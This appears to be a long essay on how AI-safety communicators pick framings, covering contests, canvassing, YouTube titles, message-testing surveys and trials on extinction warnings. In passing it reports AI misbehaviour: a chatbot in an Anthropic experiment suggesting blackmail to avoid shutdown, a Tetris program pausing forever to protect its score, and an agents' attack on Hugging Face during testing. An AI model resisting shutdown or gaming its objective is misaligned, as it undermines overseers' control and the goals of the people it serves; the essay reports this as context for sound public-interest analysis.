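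## How do communicators decide which framing to use?

For about a decade, people who worried about AI catastrophe mostly tried to persuade institutions rather than the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into convincing elite institutions that the risk was serious. People who went through the programmes they funded found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

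Some of these groups now want a mass audience and are paying people who already have one. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

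The Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme, trains creators to make content about AI. The fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that its first 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces in eight weeks in early 2026. These got an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Most of the fellows later received money or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. A second cohort of 14 began in September, and the fellowship's *Meet the fellows* lists several who will work directly with AI safety organisations.

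Funders influence the framing before a creator writes anything. The application page for the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* gives priority from September 2026 to the companies' race to replace people, incidents and growing harms, and ways that people could lose control of AI. Creators still have a lot of freedom. Frame required its first fellows to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as catastrophe. Hank Green, who made a paid post with ControlAI for his science channel, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

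Communicators have chosen framings by holding contests, trusting an editor's judgement, testing lines on strangers and counting views.

### A contest with a word limit

In 2022 CAIS, which later published the 22-word statement on extinction, offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI risk is real and important. Entries could be paragraphs of any length or one-liners of up to 25 words, and entrants posted them on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning more accurately. The contest was still part of the effort to persuade elites, since CAIS wanted arguments for policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers.

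Twenty-five words are enough for a conclusion and perhaps one reason. One of CAIS's own examples was "Inventing machines that are smarter than us is playing with fire", which doesn't say why. The better entries often used the longer format. One was about a program that had learned to play Tetris and paused the game indefinitely when it was about to lose. This example illustrates step 3 of the full argument, because the program protected its score without playing as its makers intended.

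Other entries showed what can go wrong. One left a question mark in its figure for the average expert estimate of extinction this century, "10-20% (?)". Another compared AI to corporations, which are already superhuman in some ways and often do things people dislike, then offered the same paragraph with "governments" in place of "corporations". Someone asked GPT-3, a language model of the time, for one-liners, and several of the nine it produced could have passed for human entries.

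The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) received more than 800 entries in a contest for arguments about AI risk, according to its *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*. Twenty-nine volunteers helped choose among them, CAIS staff checked the facts, and CAIS released about the top tenth. When a reader asked for a ranking by effectiveness, CAIS replied that it had too little data to rank the best 80 or so and that the order would depend on the audience. CAIS had said it would test the arguments on each audience after the contest. Until somebody did that, the list contained the arguments that people already interested in AI risk expected others to find convincing.

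CAIS then offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for longer explainers, which had to make sense to someone who had never read a book or technical paper about AI safety. It expected most winning entries to take less than 30 minutes to read or watch.

### An editor's ear

An editor can improve a framing without a contest. The essay that criticised the orangutan comparison lists three faults in short explanations of AI risk: writers forget to adapt an idea for people who lack the background, include distracting details, and compress the wording until it no longer sounds human.

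The essay's own attempts to explain training show how hard these faults are to avoid. In one version, the computer learns to produce "certain desired outputs" without humans telling the system how. A commenter pointed out that most people don't know the word "output" in this sense, and people rarely call each other "humans" in conversation. The commenter preferred a version written by the chatbot Claude, in which developers keep "tweaking random systems until they do what we want". Every word in that phrase is familiar, but the version begins by saying that the AI systems made in 2024 are different, which may leave a reader wondering what happened in 2024.

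"Until they do what we want" also introduces an error. It tells the reader that training succeeds in giving AI the intended goals, which is exactly what step 3 questions. A version that avoids all of these problems might be:

> Engineers keep adjusting an AI until it does well on their tests. They don't tell it how to do well, and afterwards they often can't work out how it manages to.

An editor who cares only about clarity could easily miss the error, because the wrong version is the easier one to read.

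The essay recommends imagining that listeners have understood the framing and asking how they would summarise it. Testing it on a real listener is better. The writer showed a partner a friend's poster for PauseAI, which was meant to explain artificial general intelligence (AI that can do many different tasks). The poster showed such an AI building a chess program and using it as a tool, and the partner thought it defined artificial general intelligence as an AI that makes chess programs.

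The author admits relying mostly on instinct and never having tested the advice rigorously. A drama teacher who read the essay guessed that ten of the hundred or so people they regularly deal with could follow the improved examples in 20 seconds. The author replied that those ten might have more influence than most. Reaching about one person in ten may be good enough for a campaign aimed at institutions, but it is a poor result for one aimed at voters.

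### Talking to strangers

Jeffrey Ladish, founder of Palisade Research, worked out his wording by talking to people in bars, airports and Ubers. He told a Frame audience that nobody outside the field knows terms such as "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that pursue a goal of their own, possibly the wrong one). So he introduces himself as an AI researcher and says, "I think we might all die." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he finds that people usually want to hear more.

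Conversation gives faster feedback than a contest, because a stranger can look puzzled or ask what a word means. But a listener who wants to hear more isn't necessarily convinced. An Uber driver, for example, would be curious about a passenger who talked about AI this way, and can't easily leave the conversation.

A political canvasser who had spent about 160 hours since 2020 trying to persuade voters in various campaigns has described a more systematic version. In spring 2026 the canvasser was working for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York whom many AI safety supporters favoured. About 90% of the voters who talked to the canvasser stayed for the full conversation about AI, which had never happened with any other issue. The canvasser counted four to eight conversations an hour as persuasive, because the voter took a leaflet or left a name and seemed, by the canvasser's own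 guess, at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. These voters had already stopped to look at campaign material.

The canvasser concluded that voters had become surprisingly open to talking about existential risk. A critic replied that the voters were agreeing to something else. When the canvasser says people "could lose control over" AI, a voter may think of employers and governments using it in ways that ordinary people can't influence. The critic compared this to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem", meaning the enthusiasts themselves, and assume that astronomers believe in alien spaceships.

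The canvasser answered that enthusiasts and astronomers can still agree to pay for better telescopes. This is a reasonable way to build a coalition, but it means dropping the claim that voters had accepted the existential risk. Another participant had found that strangers mainly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world, though they take the first more seriously. So the critic is probably wrong about some voters. The canvasser could find out how many by asking voters what losing control of AI would look like.

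### Counting views

Creators get feedback from far more people than a canvasser can meet. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. At first hardly anyone watched it. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views, more than the estimated total views for everything the first Frame cohort made.

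The change of title may not explain all of the increase in views, since YouTube's recommendations can revive a video for other reasons. Even if it does, people choose whether to click before they hear the explanation, so the view count mostly measures the title's appeal. The word "murder" may be defensible if the paper contains what Spartz says it does, but it shifts attention from the experiment's best-known result to a detail. It also gives people who see the title and scroll past no reason to think the video is about an experiment.

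Funders use audience figures too. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a plan to pay twenty creators for three months, justifies the cost by estimating that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. A proposal on the funding site Manifund would pay creators according to a video's views after seven days: $100 for 5,000 to 50,000, $200 for up to 100,000 and $400 above that. A creator whose video is just under 50,000 views could double the fee if a slightly more alarming title attracted enough extra viewers.

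Austin Chen, who co-founded Frame, and Marcus Abramovitch tried to correct for this. As *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* explains, they multiplied watch time by three quality factors, including the fidelity of the message. This is better than counting only views, but multiplication lets a large audience make up for a distorted message. If the other factors are equal, a video watched for a million minutes with a fidelity of 0.3 beats one watched for 250,000 minutes with a perfect fidelity of 1, by 300,000 to 250,000. And if fidelity can't go below zero, a video that leaves viewers with false beliefs never counts as worse than no video.

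*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* also argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Martin Percy, commenting on Chen and Abramovitch's work, raised the more basic problem that YouTube doesn't tell creators whether viewers understood a video, changed their minds or did anything differently. In his view, the analysis could therefore measure only cost and viewing time. Finding out what the "murder" title taught people would require asking them.

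### Blunt or tested

MIRI dislikes adjusting its message to its audience. A blogger giving grants for AI safety once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with Harvard graduates or famous spokespeople. MIRI answered "moral clarity". As he describes it, MIRI thinks the public is sick of focus-group-tested language and might turn against AI if someone stated the danger plainly. Moderates in AI safety, including the blogger, think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. He notes that both camps sincerely believe what they say and don't want to change it for publicity, but that each also thinks its own message is better publicity.

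The two camps would give different prominence to one passage in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It proposes an international ban on advanced AI work. As a last resort, countries would enforce the ban by bombing data centres in states that refuse to comply, even if those states threaten nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares made this passage very prominent. The blogger thinks the proposal follows from the book's assumptions and resembles ordinary arms control, but he would have mentioned it only briefly, because hostile critics love to say that Yudkowsky wants to start nuclear wars.

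A professional message tester would almost certainly have cut the book's passage about bombing. Engagious replaced parts of its script between its summer sessions when they failed to persuade people. But someone who supports a treaty after a pleasant description of it, and only later hears about the bombing, may feel deceived and stop trusting the whole campaign. A one-evening focus group can't measure that loss of trust, though it can measure the opposite risk, that some readers will put the book down when they reach the bombing.

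The blogger's own experience also suggests that advisers should be modest. Years ago he and others gently suggested to Yudkowsky that he had better uses for his time than writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and the blogger still meets MIT students who admit in private that it brought them into AI safety. A focus group would probably have advised against it too. But one success doesn't show that untested projects usually work, since people tend to forget the ones that fail.

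Testing and candour are easier to combine than either side suggests. The script from the Engagious sessions still includes the threat from AI itself, but not at the start. MIRI could test which of several blunt sentences people understand best without giving up any of its views. The two sides would disagree if testing showed that a communicator's main reason for concern was unpopular. MIRI would give that reason anyway, while a firm hired to win support would recommend leading with something else.

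### Does choosing for persuasion reward falsehood?

Soon after CAIS announced its contest, a LessWrong member complained that it rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true, paid for only one side, and asked for one-liners. The critic accepted that the contest might be worth running anyway, but wanted people to feel some embarrassment about such projects so they wouldn't start them lightly. The moderators then took the announcement off the forum's front page, which they reserve for posts that explain rather than persuade.

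The organisers replied that their rules already excluded misleading arguments and that they wanted arguments that were both sound and effective. Another defender said that every movement has people who work on slogans. Someone answered that this would excuse anything movements commonly do. Several members suggested also paying for arguments against AI risk. One organiser said the contest was meant to produce outreach material, not to host a debate, but that the group would discuss the idea. Another member saw no sense in paying for the other side's best lines. A third hoped that if the danger was real, an open competition would show it.

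A rule against misleading entries works only as well as fact-checkers enforce it. Suppose 400 of 800 entries are accurate and 400 are misleading, and exaggeration makes a misleading entry twice as likely to reach the top 80. The top 80 will then contain about 53 misleading entries and 27 accurate ones. If fact-checkers catch 90% of the misleading ones, about 5 remain, so roughly one in six published entries is misleading. If they had instead checked all 800 entries, with no selection for persuasion, 40 misleading entries would have remained beside 400 accurate ones, so one in eleven would have been misleading.

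These numbers are invented, and the effect would reverse if accurate lines were more persuasive. But the example shows why the organisers' reply is incomplete. Even with honest judges and a clear rule, selecting for persuasion can increase the share of errors that get through, because lines with errors the judges miss are also selected for persuasiveness.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a related charge against AI's opponents in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. After a large British study found that warnings of extinction had mostly failed and that warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, he expected many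 more messages about those topics. He asks whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whatever concern will sway people at the moment.

A campaigner can reply that people often have several sincere concerns and have to mention one first. Members of a coalition also need to agree only on what to do, not on why. The Future of Life Institute's Ben Cumming points to figures as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same side. This argument is a good defence of a coalition, but not of a speaker who fears extinction, cares little about data centres and talks about them because the topic tests well. The contest entry about corporations and governments is a borderline case. Its author may well have believed both versions, but an audience that heard only one would get a misleading idea of whom the author blamed.

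Ng isn't neutral either. He supports a federal law that would stop states from limiting AI development, and he is glad that when the extinction argument was spreading, "our community beat it back." His question about consistency is still fair, and his opponents can ask him the same question.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief and now the founder of an AI super PAC, more broadly blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. The evidence for this is thin. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, after job losses and damage to relationships. People therefore seem to dislike AI mostly for reasons unrelated to existential risk, though Ng would point out that campaigners have started to use those reasons too.

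Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump also accuse the movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, which shares some early donors with the movement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates aren't warning about AI to help AI companies. But he thinks many of them risk being too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

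The most serious accusation comes from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who blamed "doomers" and their inflammatory rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In it, they tell ordinary readers to talk to people, protest and vote, and a crime by one reader wouldn't show that the book's claims are false. But even an accurate warning that everyone may die could lead somebody to violence, so communicators have good reason to tell people what they can lawfully do, whatever framing they choose.

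### What would count as accurate enough?

Communicators would do better to judge a framing by what listeners believe afterwards, including what they infer from things the speaker never said. Requiring only that every sentence be true isn't enough, because Spartz's title may pass that test, and so might a script about data centres by someone who doesn't care about them.

A LessWrong member proposed testing arguments for the CAIS contest with a multiple-choice version of an ideological Turing test. After hearing an argument, people would try to answer questions as someone who holds the view would. A bare slogan would do badly because it doesn't tell them enough to answer the questions. But the test shows only that people understand what worried researchers think, and they could do well even if the researchers were wrong, so it would also need some factual questions.

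Pollsters could ask viewers of the "murder" video whether the events took place in an experiment and whether anybody died, and ask viewers of the plane comparison how many researchers answered the question and what they estimated. If a large share of viewers got these wrong, and viewers of a plainer version did not, the framing would be misleading even if its maker could defend every word. The Future of Life Institute, which already requires creators to disclose its support, could also pay for two or three such questions, since YouTube won't provide the answers.

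This would catch false beliefs but not one-sidedness, because a speaker can mention only the facts that favour one conclusion. The best remedy for one-sidedness seems to be another suggestion from the contest's critics, that CAIS spend part of the prize money on refutations of the entries. This would pay sceptics to find errors that friendly judges missed and, unlike prizes for the opposing side, would not give anyone a new slogan.

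## Does naming extinction move the public or put it off?

A campaigner who fears that AI will kill everyone can say so in the first sentence, as PauseAI often does, or can start with lost jobs or chatbots that harm children and bring up extinction later or not at all. Engagious's script uses a version of the second approach, moving from present problems to future ones.

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for starting with risks close to people's own lives. They think the risk of extinction is real but complain that years of warnings haven't produced a mass movement. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that has held steady. Yet the public ranks AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When an issue ranks low, officials and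 lobbyists can settle it among themselves. Trippenbach and his colleagues therefore wanted to know which messages would get people to act, rather than just tell a pollster they were worried.

### Eighteen messages, four at a time

Researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to.

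This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Market researchers like it because it forces people to choose between messages. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to give them all high marks.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk scored lowest.

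A simple way to score a message in a MaxDiff test is to subtract its "least" picks from its "most" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. Each respondent saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats, so the whole sample saw 63,780, and each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,543 times. In an invented example, a message picked as "most" 1,200 times and as "least" 500 times scores (1,200 − 500) / 3,543, or about 0.20. A message with the counts reversed scores about −0.20, and a score of zero means a message got as many "most" picks as "least" picks.

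Some messages have to score below zero, even if all of them are good. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the survey produced 15,945 of each. If all the messages appear equally often, their scores therefore average zero.

A MaxDiff test might compare just four messages, which raise the share of people who would sign a petition from 30% with no message to 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%. Respondents who judge the messages accurately will always pick the last one as the weakest, so it will get the worst possible score, −1, even though it persuades an extra 15 people in every hundred to sign. If all four messages put people off instead, the least bad one will get the best score. A campaigner can therefore use a MaxDiff test to choose a message when there is room for only one, but not to find out whether talking about extinction helps, does nothing or backfires.

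The ranking also depends on which messages were tested. None of the 18 was about the environment. If the list had included messages about data centres and respondents had preferred them to messages about jobs, the jobs score would have been lower even if people cared just as much about jobs.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down a theme's average. That happened to mental health, where respondents disliked a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. The other two messages averaged zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the tactic, and they tried to keep the messages similar in length. But three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and a better one might have ranked a place or two higher.

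In the detailed results from Trippenbach and his colleagues, existential risk ranked worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Their summary overstates the result by saying that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

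The first place for jobs also needs a caveat, because respondents in a MaxDiff test are predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. Somebody who sincerely picks a message about jobs as the most likely to make them call a senator may retrain instead.

### Three explanations, none of them tested

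Trippenbach and his colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid thoughts of death, have poor intuitions about exponential growth, and don't engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects. The message test didn't examine why people ranked the messages as they did, and Trippenbach and his colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three reasons applies to AI.

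The claim about death draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention but doesn't keep it. The results don't fit the theory well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and messages about them did better. Trippenbach and his colleagues' most powerful example of a proximate harm is the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and their focus groups kept returning to such cases. If thoughts of death drove people away, these messages and examples should have done so too. Perhaps only thoughts of one's own death have this effect. A researcher could test this by comparing responses to a message in which AI kills "you" and one in which it kills other people.

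Trippenbach and his colleagues think people find forecasts of self-improving AI unrealistic because they underestimate exponential growth. In the old chessboard story, for example, someone puts one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The 64th square needs about nine quintillion grains, and hardly anybody guesses a number close to that. But this bias affects even highly educated people who know about it, so it doesn't easily explain why a minority finds the forecasts convincing. It also applies only to messages about rapid growth, which a one-sentence warning about extinction doesn't describe.

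The claim about personal reference fits the ranking best, since most people have a job or a child or know someone who does. But respondents aged 65 and over with adult children engaged most with both the jobs and children themes, and few of them can have been worried about their own careers. People without children ranked the children's theme second. Maybe the harm only has to reach somebody the listener can picture, such as a grandchild. The research behind the personal reference claim is also largely about memory. People remember information better if they have related it to themselves, but that doesn't mean they will act on it.

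Trippenbach and his colleagues raise a counterexample themselves. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion even though nuclear war is also an abstract threat to nearly everyone. They answer that schoolchildren knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities. This is a good answer, but it implies that extinction messages could become more effective if people acquire a similar reference point for AI. The agents' attack on Hugging Face, which strongly impressed Engagious's participants, may be one, and it came about nine months after the message test.

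People might also rank extinction last because they think it unlikely or far off, or doubt that a petition could prevent it. Trippenbach and his colleagues cite polls in which both experts and the public consider catastrophe unlikely, and Rethink Priorities heard much the same from people who disagreed with the CAIS statement. Communicators need to know whether the obstacle is avoidance or disbelief, because gentler wording might help people who avoid the subject out of a fear of death, but people who don't believe the claim need evidence, and may be right to doubt it until they see some.

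### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action more directly. In a funding proposal on Manifund, it described a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who worry about AI and the few who act. It proposed to have different groups of survey participants read about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance or existential risk, and then measure both what people intended to do and what they did. The proposal budgeted for about 1,600 participants, but the trial, published in March 2026, had 3,467, all British adults.

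This design avoids the main weakness of MaxDiff, which is that people have to compare messages and guess which would move them. The trial assigns people their reading at random, so any later difference between the groups in willingness to act is due to either the reading or luck. Social Change Lab also preregistered the trial, which means it committed to an analysis plan before seeing the data and couldn't go looking for the most striking result afterwards.

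The study scored harms on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all the harms. This seems to be the British study that worried Andrew Ng.

When the top item on an index scores exactly 100, researchers have usually rescaled the results, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Its meaning depends on where the researchers put zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who read nothing about AI rate their willingness to act at 4 out of 10, and people who read about environmental harms rate theirs at 5. If zero stands for the first group's level, a score of 14 means that readers of the extinction text rated their willingness at 4.14, slightly higher than if they had read nothing. If zero stands for no willingness at all, 14 means a rating of 0.7,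 and the extinction text lowered willingness from 4 to 0.7. A short text is unlikely to have such a large effect, so the extinction text probably increased willingness a little, and the environmental text increased it about seven times as much.

More than a quarter of the participants reportedly then signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence of action than a rating, though signing at the end of a survey takes almost no effort. The figure also combines all participants, so it doesn't show whether those who read about data centres signed more often than those who read about extinction, which is the comparison needed to support the ranking.

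Even in a trial of this size, the groups are fairly small. The proposal had eight, and if the trial kept that number, each had about 430 people. When a quarter of each group signs, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 6 percentage points between two groups. The difference between index scores of 100 and 14 may well be real, but harms with similar scores could swap ranks if the trial were repeated.

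Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, so a sceptic might distrust the finding that the environmental framing came first. Randomisation and preregistration make it hard for researchers to steer a result, but researchers still write the texts, and a writer who knows the climate movement may write better about water and electricity.

Extinction came last in both the American and British studies, which used different methods and wording, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one questionnaire. Jobs came first in the United States but got little more than half of the top score in Britain. The countries may differ, but the American test also never compared jobs with the environment. The focus groups suggest another reason. Workers can't ask anyone in particular to stop AI from taking their jobs, whereas people who live near a proposed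 data centre can ask the council to refuse permission. If so, people act on harms they think they can do something about, and a campaigner could make extinction more moving by attaching it to a specific, winnable demand, though neither study tested this.

News also affects the answers. The British participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their writing during the peak week of the scandal over fake nude images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both studies came before the agents' attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

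Some people see the same ranking outside surveys, but the comparison they use is a poor test of the extinction message. They point out that about 300 people joined PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and the march wasn't only about extinction. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and the marchers' concerns included labour, art and democracy. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people, and the growth may be due to the broader coalition or to eight more months of news about AI. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded both Pull the Plug and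 Extinction Rebellion, told Transformer that the movement doesn't have to choose between present and future harms.

### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

After the CAIS statement in 2023, some critics feared that talk of extinction would work too well and distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an opinion piece for *Time*, that people should discuss both.

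Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harms or a benefit, then said how concerned they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more than catastrophe did.

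That is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one AI danger makes a person worry less about others. It doesn't rebut critics who were thinking of institutions, such as a parliamentary committee with time for only one inquiry or a newspaper with only one front page. To find out whether attention to extinction has displaced other issues there, researchers would have to study agendas and budgets rather than headlines and attitudes.

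The experiments also help to interpret the two rankings, because they show that an extinction message can raise concern and so can have some effect even if it comes last in a comparison. They count slightly against the terror management explanation, since people who were dismissing a threat to their lives shouldn't become more concerned about it. A defender of that explanation could reply that people dismiss the threat later, after the headline's effect has worn off. Longer material such as articles and talks may do more than a headline, but raising concern doesn't establish an effect on action, and the British trial's results on action are discouraging.

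Naming extinction doesn't seem to put the public off. Most people become slightly more worried but then do very little, or at least less than they would for almost any other harm researchers have tested.

### A few people or a great many

Campaigners who lead with extinction can accept all this and answer that they don't need most people.

ControlAI, which takes its message directly to politicians, says that more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties support its calls for stronger safeguards on advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. A team of only three people reportedly won this support while talking openly about extinction. This at least shows that raising the subject doesn't necessarily put politicians off.

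It is weaker evidence that naming extinction persuaded them. Nobody randomly assigned some politicians to hear about jobs instead, and the ones who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than the rest. An MP can also support stronger safeguards because of deepfakes or cyberattacks without believing that AI might kill everyone. A meeting also gives a campaigner half an hour to explain the argument step by step and take questions, whereas the Americans in the MaxDiff test had a single sentence.

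The work with politicians conflicts less with *From Catastrophic to Concrete* than it appears to. If officials and organised interests decide an issue that ranks low with the public, a small group can make a lot of progress by persuading officials. Trippenbach and his colleagues doubt that this will work in the United States, where they think the technology lobby would win a contest that gets little public attention. A hundred parliamentarians are also a small minority in a Parliament with well over a thousand members, and they risk little by declaring support until there is a vote that the government or the industry wants to win.

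Volunteers are another exception to the averages. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. A 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before joined Pull the Plug after the same two events and was soon filming a protest at a technology industry dinner. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning, and protests bring in volunteers too. The warning therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, but it doesn't seem to have put these people off.

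Studies like the two rankings could easily miss such an effect. Suppose one message gets 10% of listeners to sign a petition and none to volunteer, while another gets 4% to sign and one in 500 to volunteer. The first would score higher on average willingness to act. In a sample of 1,063, the second would produce about two volunteers, too few to notice. Among a million listeners, it would produce 2,000, more than six times the membership of Pull the Plug, which has roughly 300 members.

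In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues observe that the people already working on AI safety were all moved by early warnings of mortal danger. They take this as a sign that such people are unusual and shouldn't expect the public to react as they did. That is sensible advice for anyone trying to win an election, but the same fact is a reason to keep talking about mortal danger for someone who needs a few hundred more people like them.

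The aims of recruiting organisers and recruiting signatories can conflict. Many people who worry about deepfakes or unemployment think the extinction argument is wrong, and some think it promotes AI companies by making their products sound powerful. These people may stay away from a movement that campaigns on extinction. A campaign can use one message for organisers and another for signatories, but this avoids the conflict only while neither group sees the other's message.

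### Would support won on jobs carry over?

Trippenbach and his colleagues hope that pressure over many everyday harms, including those to jobs and children, will add up to what they call "policy demand". Anger about teenagers and chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single cause, "the environment". They caution that the comparison is not a prediction, and that a campaign could stall at parental controls and warning labels.

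The search data they collected show a hint of such a link. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the CAIS statement and the British government's AI safety summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" also had a small peak that month. Trippenbach and his colleagues call this peak incidental, but a few people who looked up the suicide story may have gone on to read about the risk of extinction. Search figures fluctuate with the news, so this is weak evidence.

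The objection is that many remedies for everyday harms would not reduce the danger from superintelligence. A retraining fund helps people whose jobs disappear, and an age limit keeps children away from companion chatbots, but neither affects what a company may build. If a council turns down a data centre, it may just be built in the next county. A company could pay generous compensation to everyone who fears for their income and still build a system that it can't control.

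Testing before release overlaps more with what people worried about extinction want, though less than the shared name suggests. Checking how a chatbot talks to a distressed 14-year-old helps protect children, but detecting loss of control requires finding out whether a system behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, which takes different methods and staff. The danger may also arise before release. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so a rule that applied only to finished products wouldn't have covered it.

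The spillover theory has some historical support. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, took her own life in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm online, and her father's campaign helped produce the Online Safety Act. The Act went far beyond self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But the other harms it covers also involve things people see or do online, so moving from those to superintelligence would be a bigger jump.

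In 2025, California passed a law that makes leading AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It followed a stronger bill, whose stated purpose was also to address catastrophic risk, that the governor had vetoed the year before. California also passed a law on companion chatbots in the 2025 session, but the earlier bill suggests that concern for children didn't carry the catastrophic-risk law. If anything, legislators acted on catastrophic risk because people had talked to them about it.

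Researchers could test this by asking people about particular policies instead of their general willingness to act. Suppose a message about jobs raises support for a retraining fund by 10 points and for a ban on superintelligence by 1, while a message about extinction raises support for the ban by 4 and has no effect on support for the fund. The jobs message would probably look better if the test used a petition for "AI regulation", but the extinction message would work better for a campaigner who wants the ban. Neither the American test nor the published results of the British trial distinguish between these outcomes.

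The choice of message may not matter very much for moderate measures like the ones Engagious tested, which even unworried participants supported. But a worldwide halt would mean giving up or delaying the medicines and prosperity that AI companies promise. People might accept that to avoid extinction, but they are less likely to accept it to save jobs that a tax or a subsidy could protect with less sacrifice. A campaign that has never mentioned extinction will struggle to explain why it is asking for so much.

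## How much does a short explanation change what people believe?

People won't give up much to prevent a catastrophe unless they believe it could happen. Studies that rank messages show which ones people prefer, but not whether a message changes anyone's beliefs. In a few other studies, researchers asked people for their views after a story, article, essay or talk. In most of these, people were somewhat more concerned afterwards, but hardly any of the studies tested whether people understood AI better.

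### Stories with a victim

The researchers who preferred Karnofsky's example of a population of AIs to Yudkowsky's example of a strawberry had tested short stories on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. The stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. One version of each story described a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

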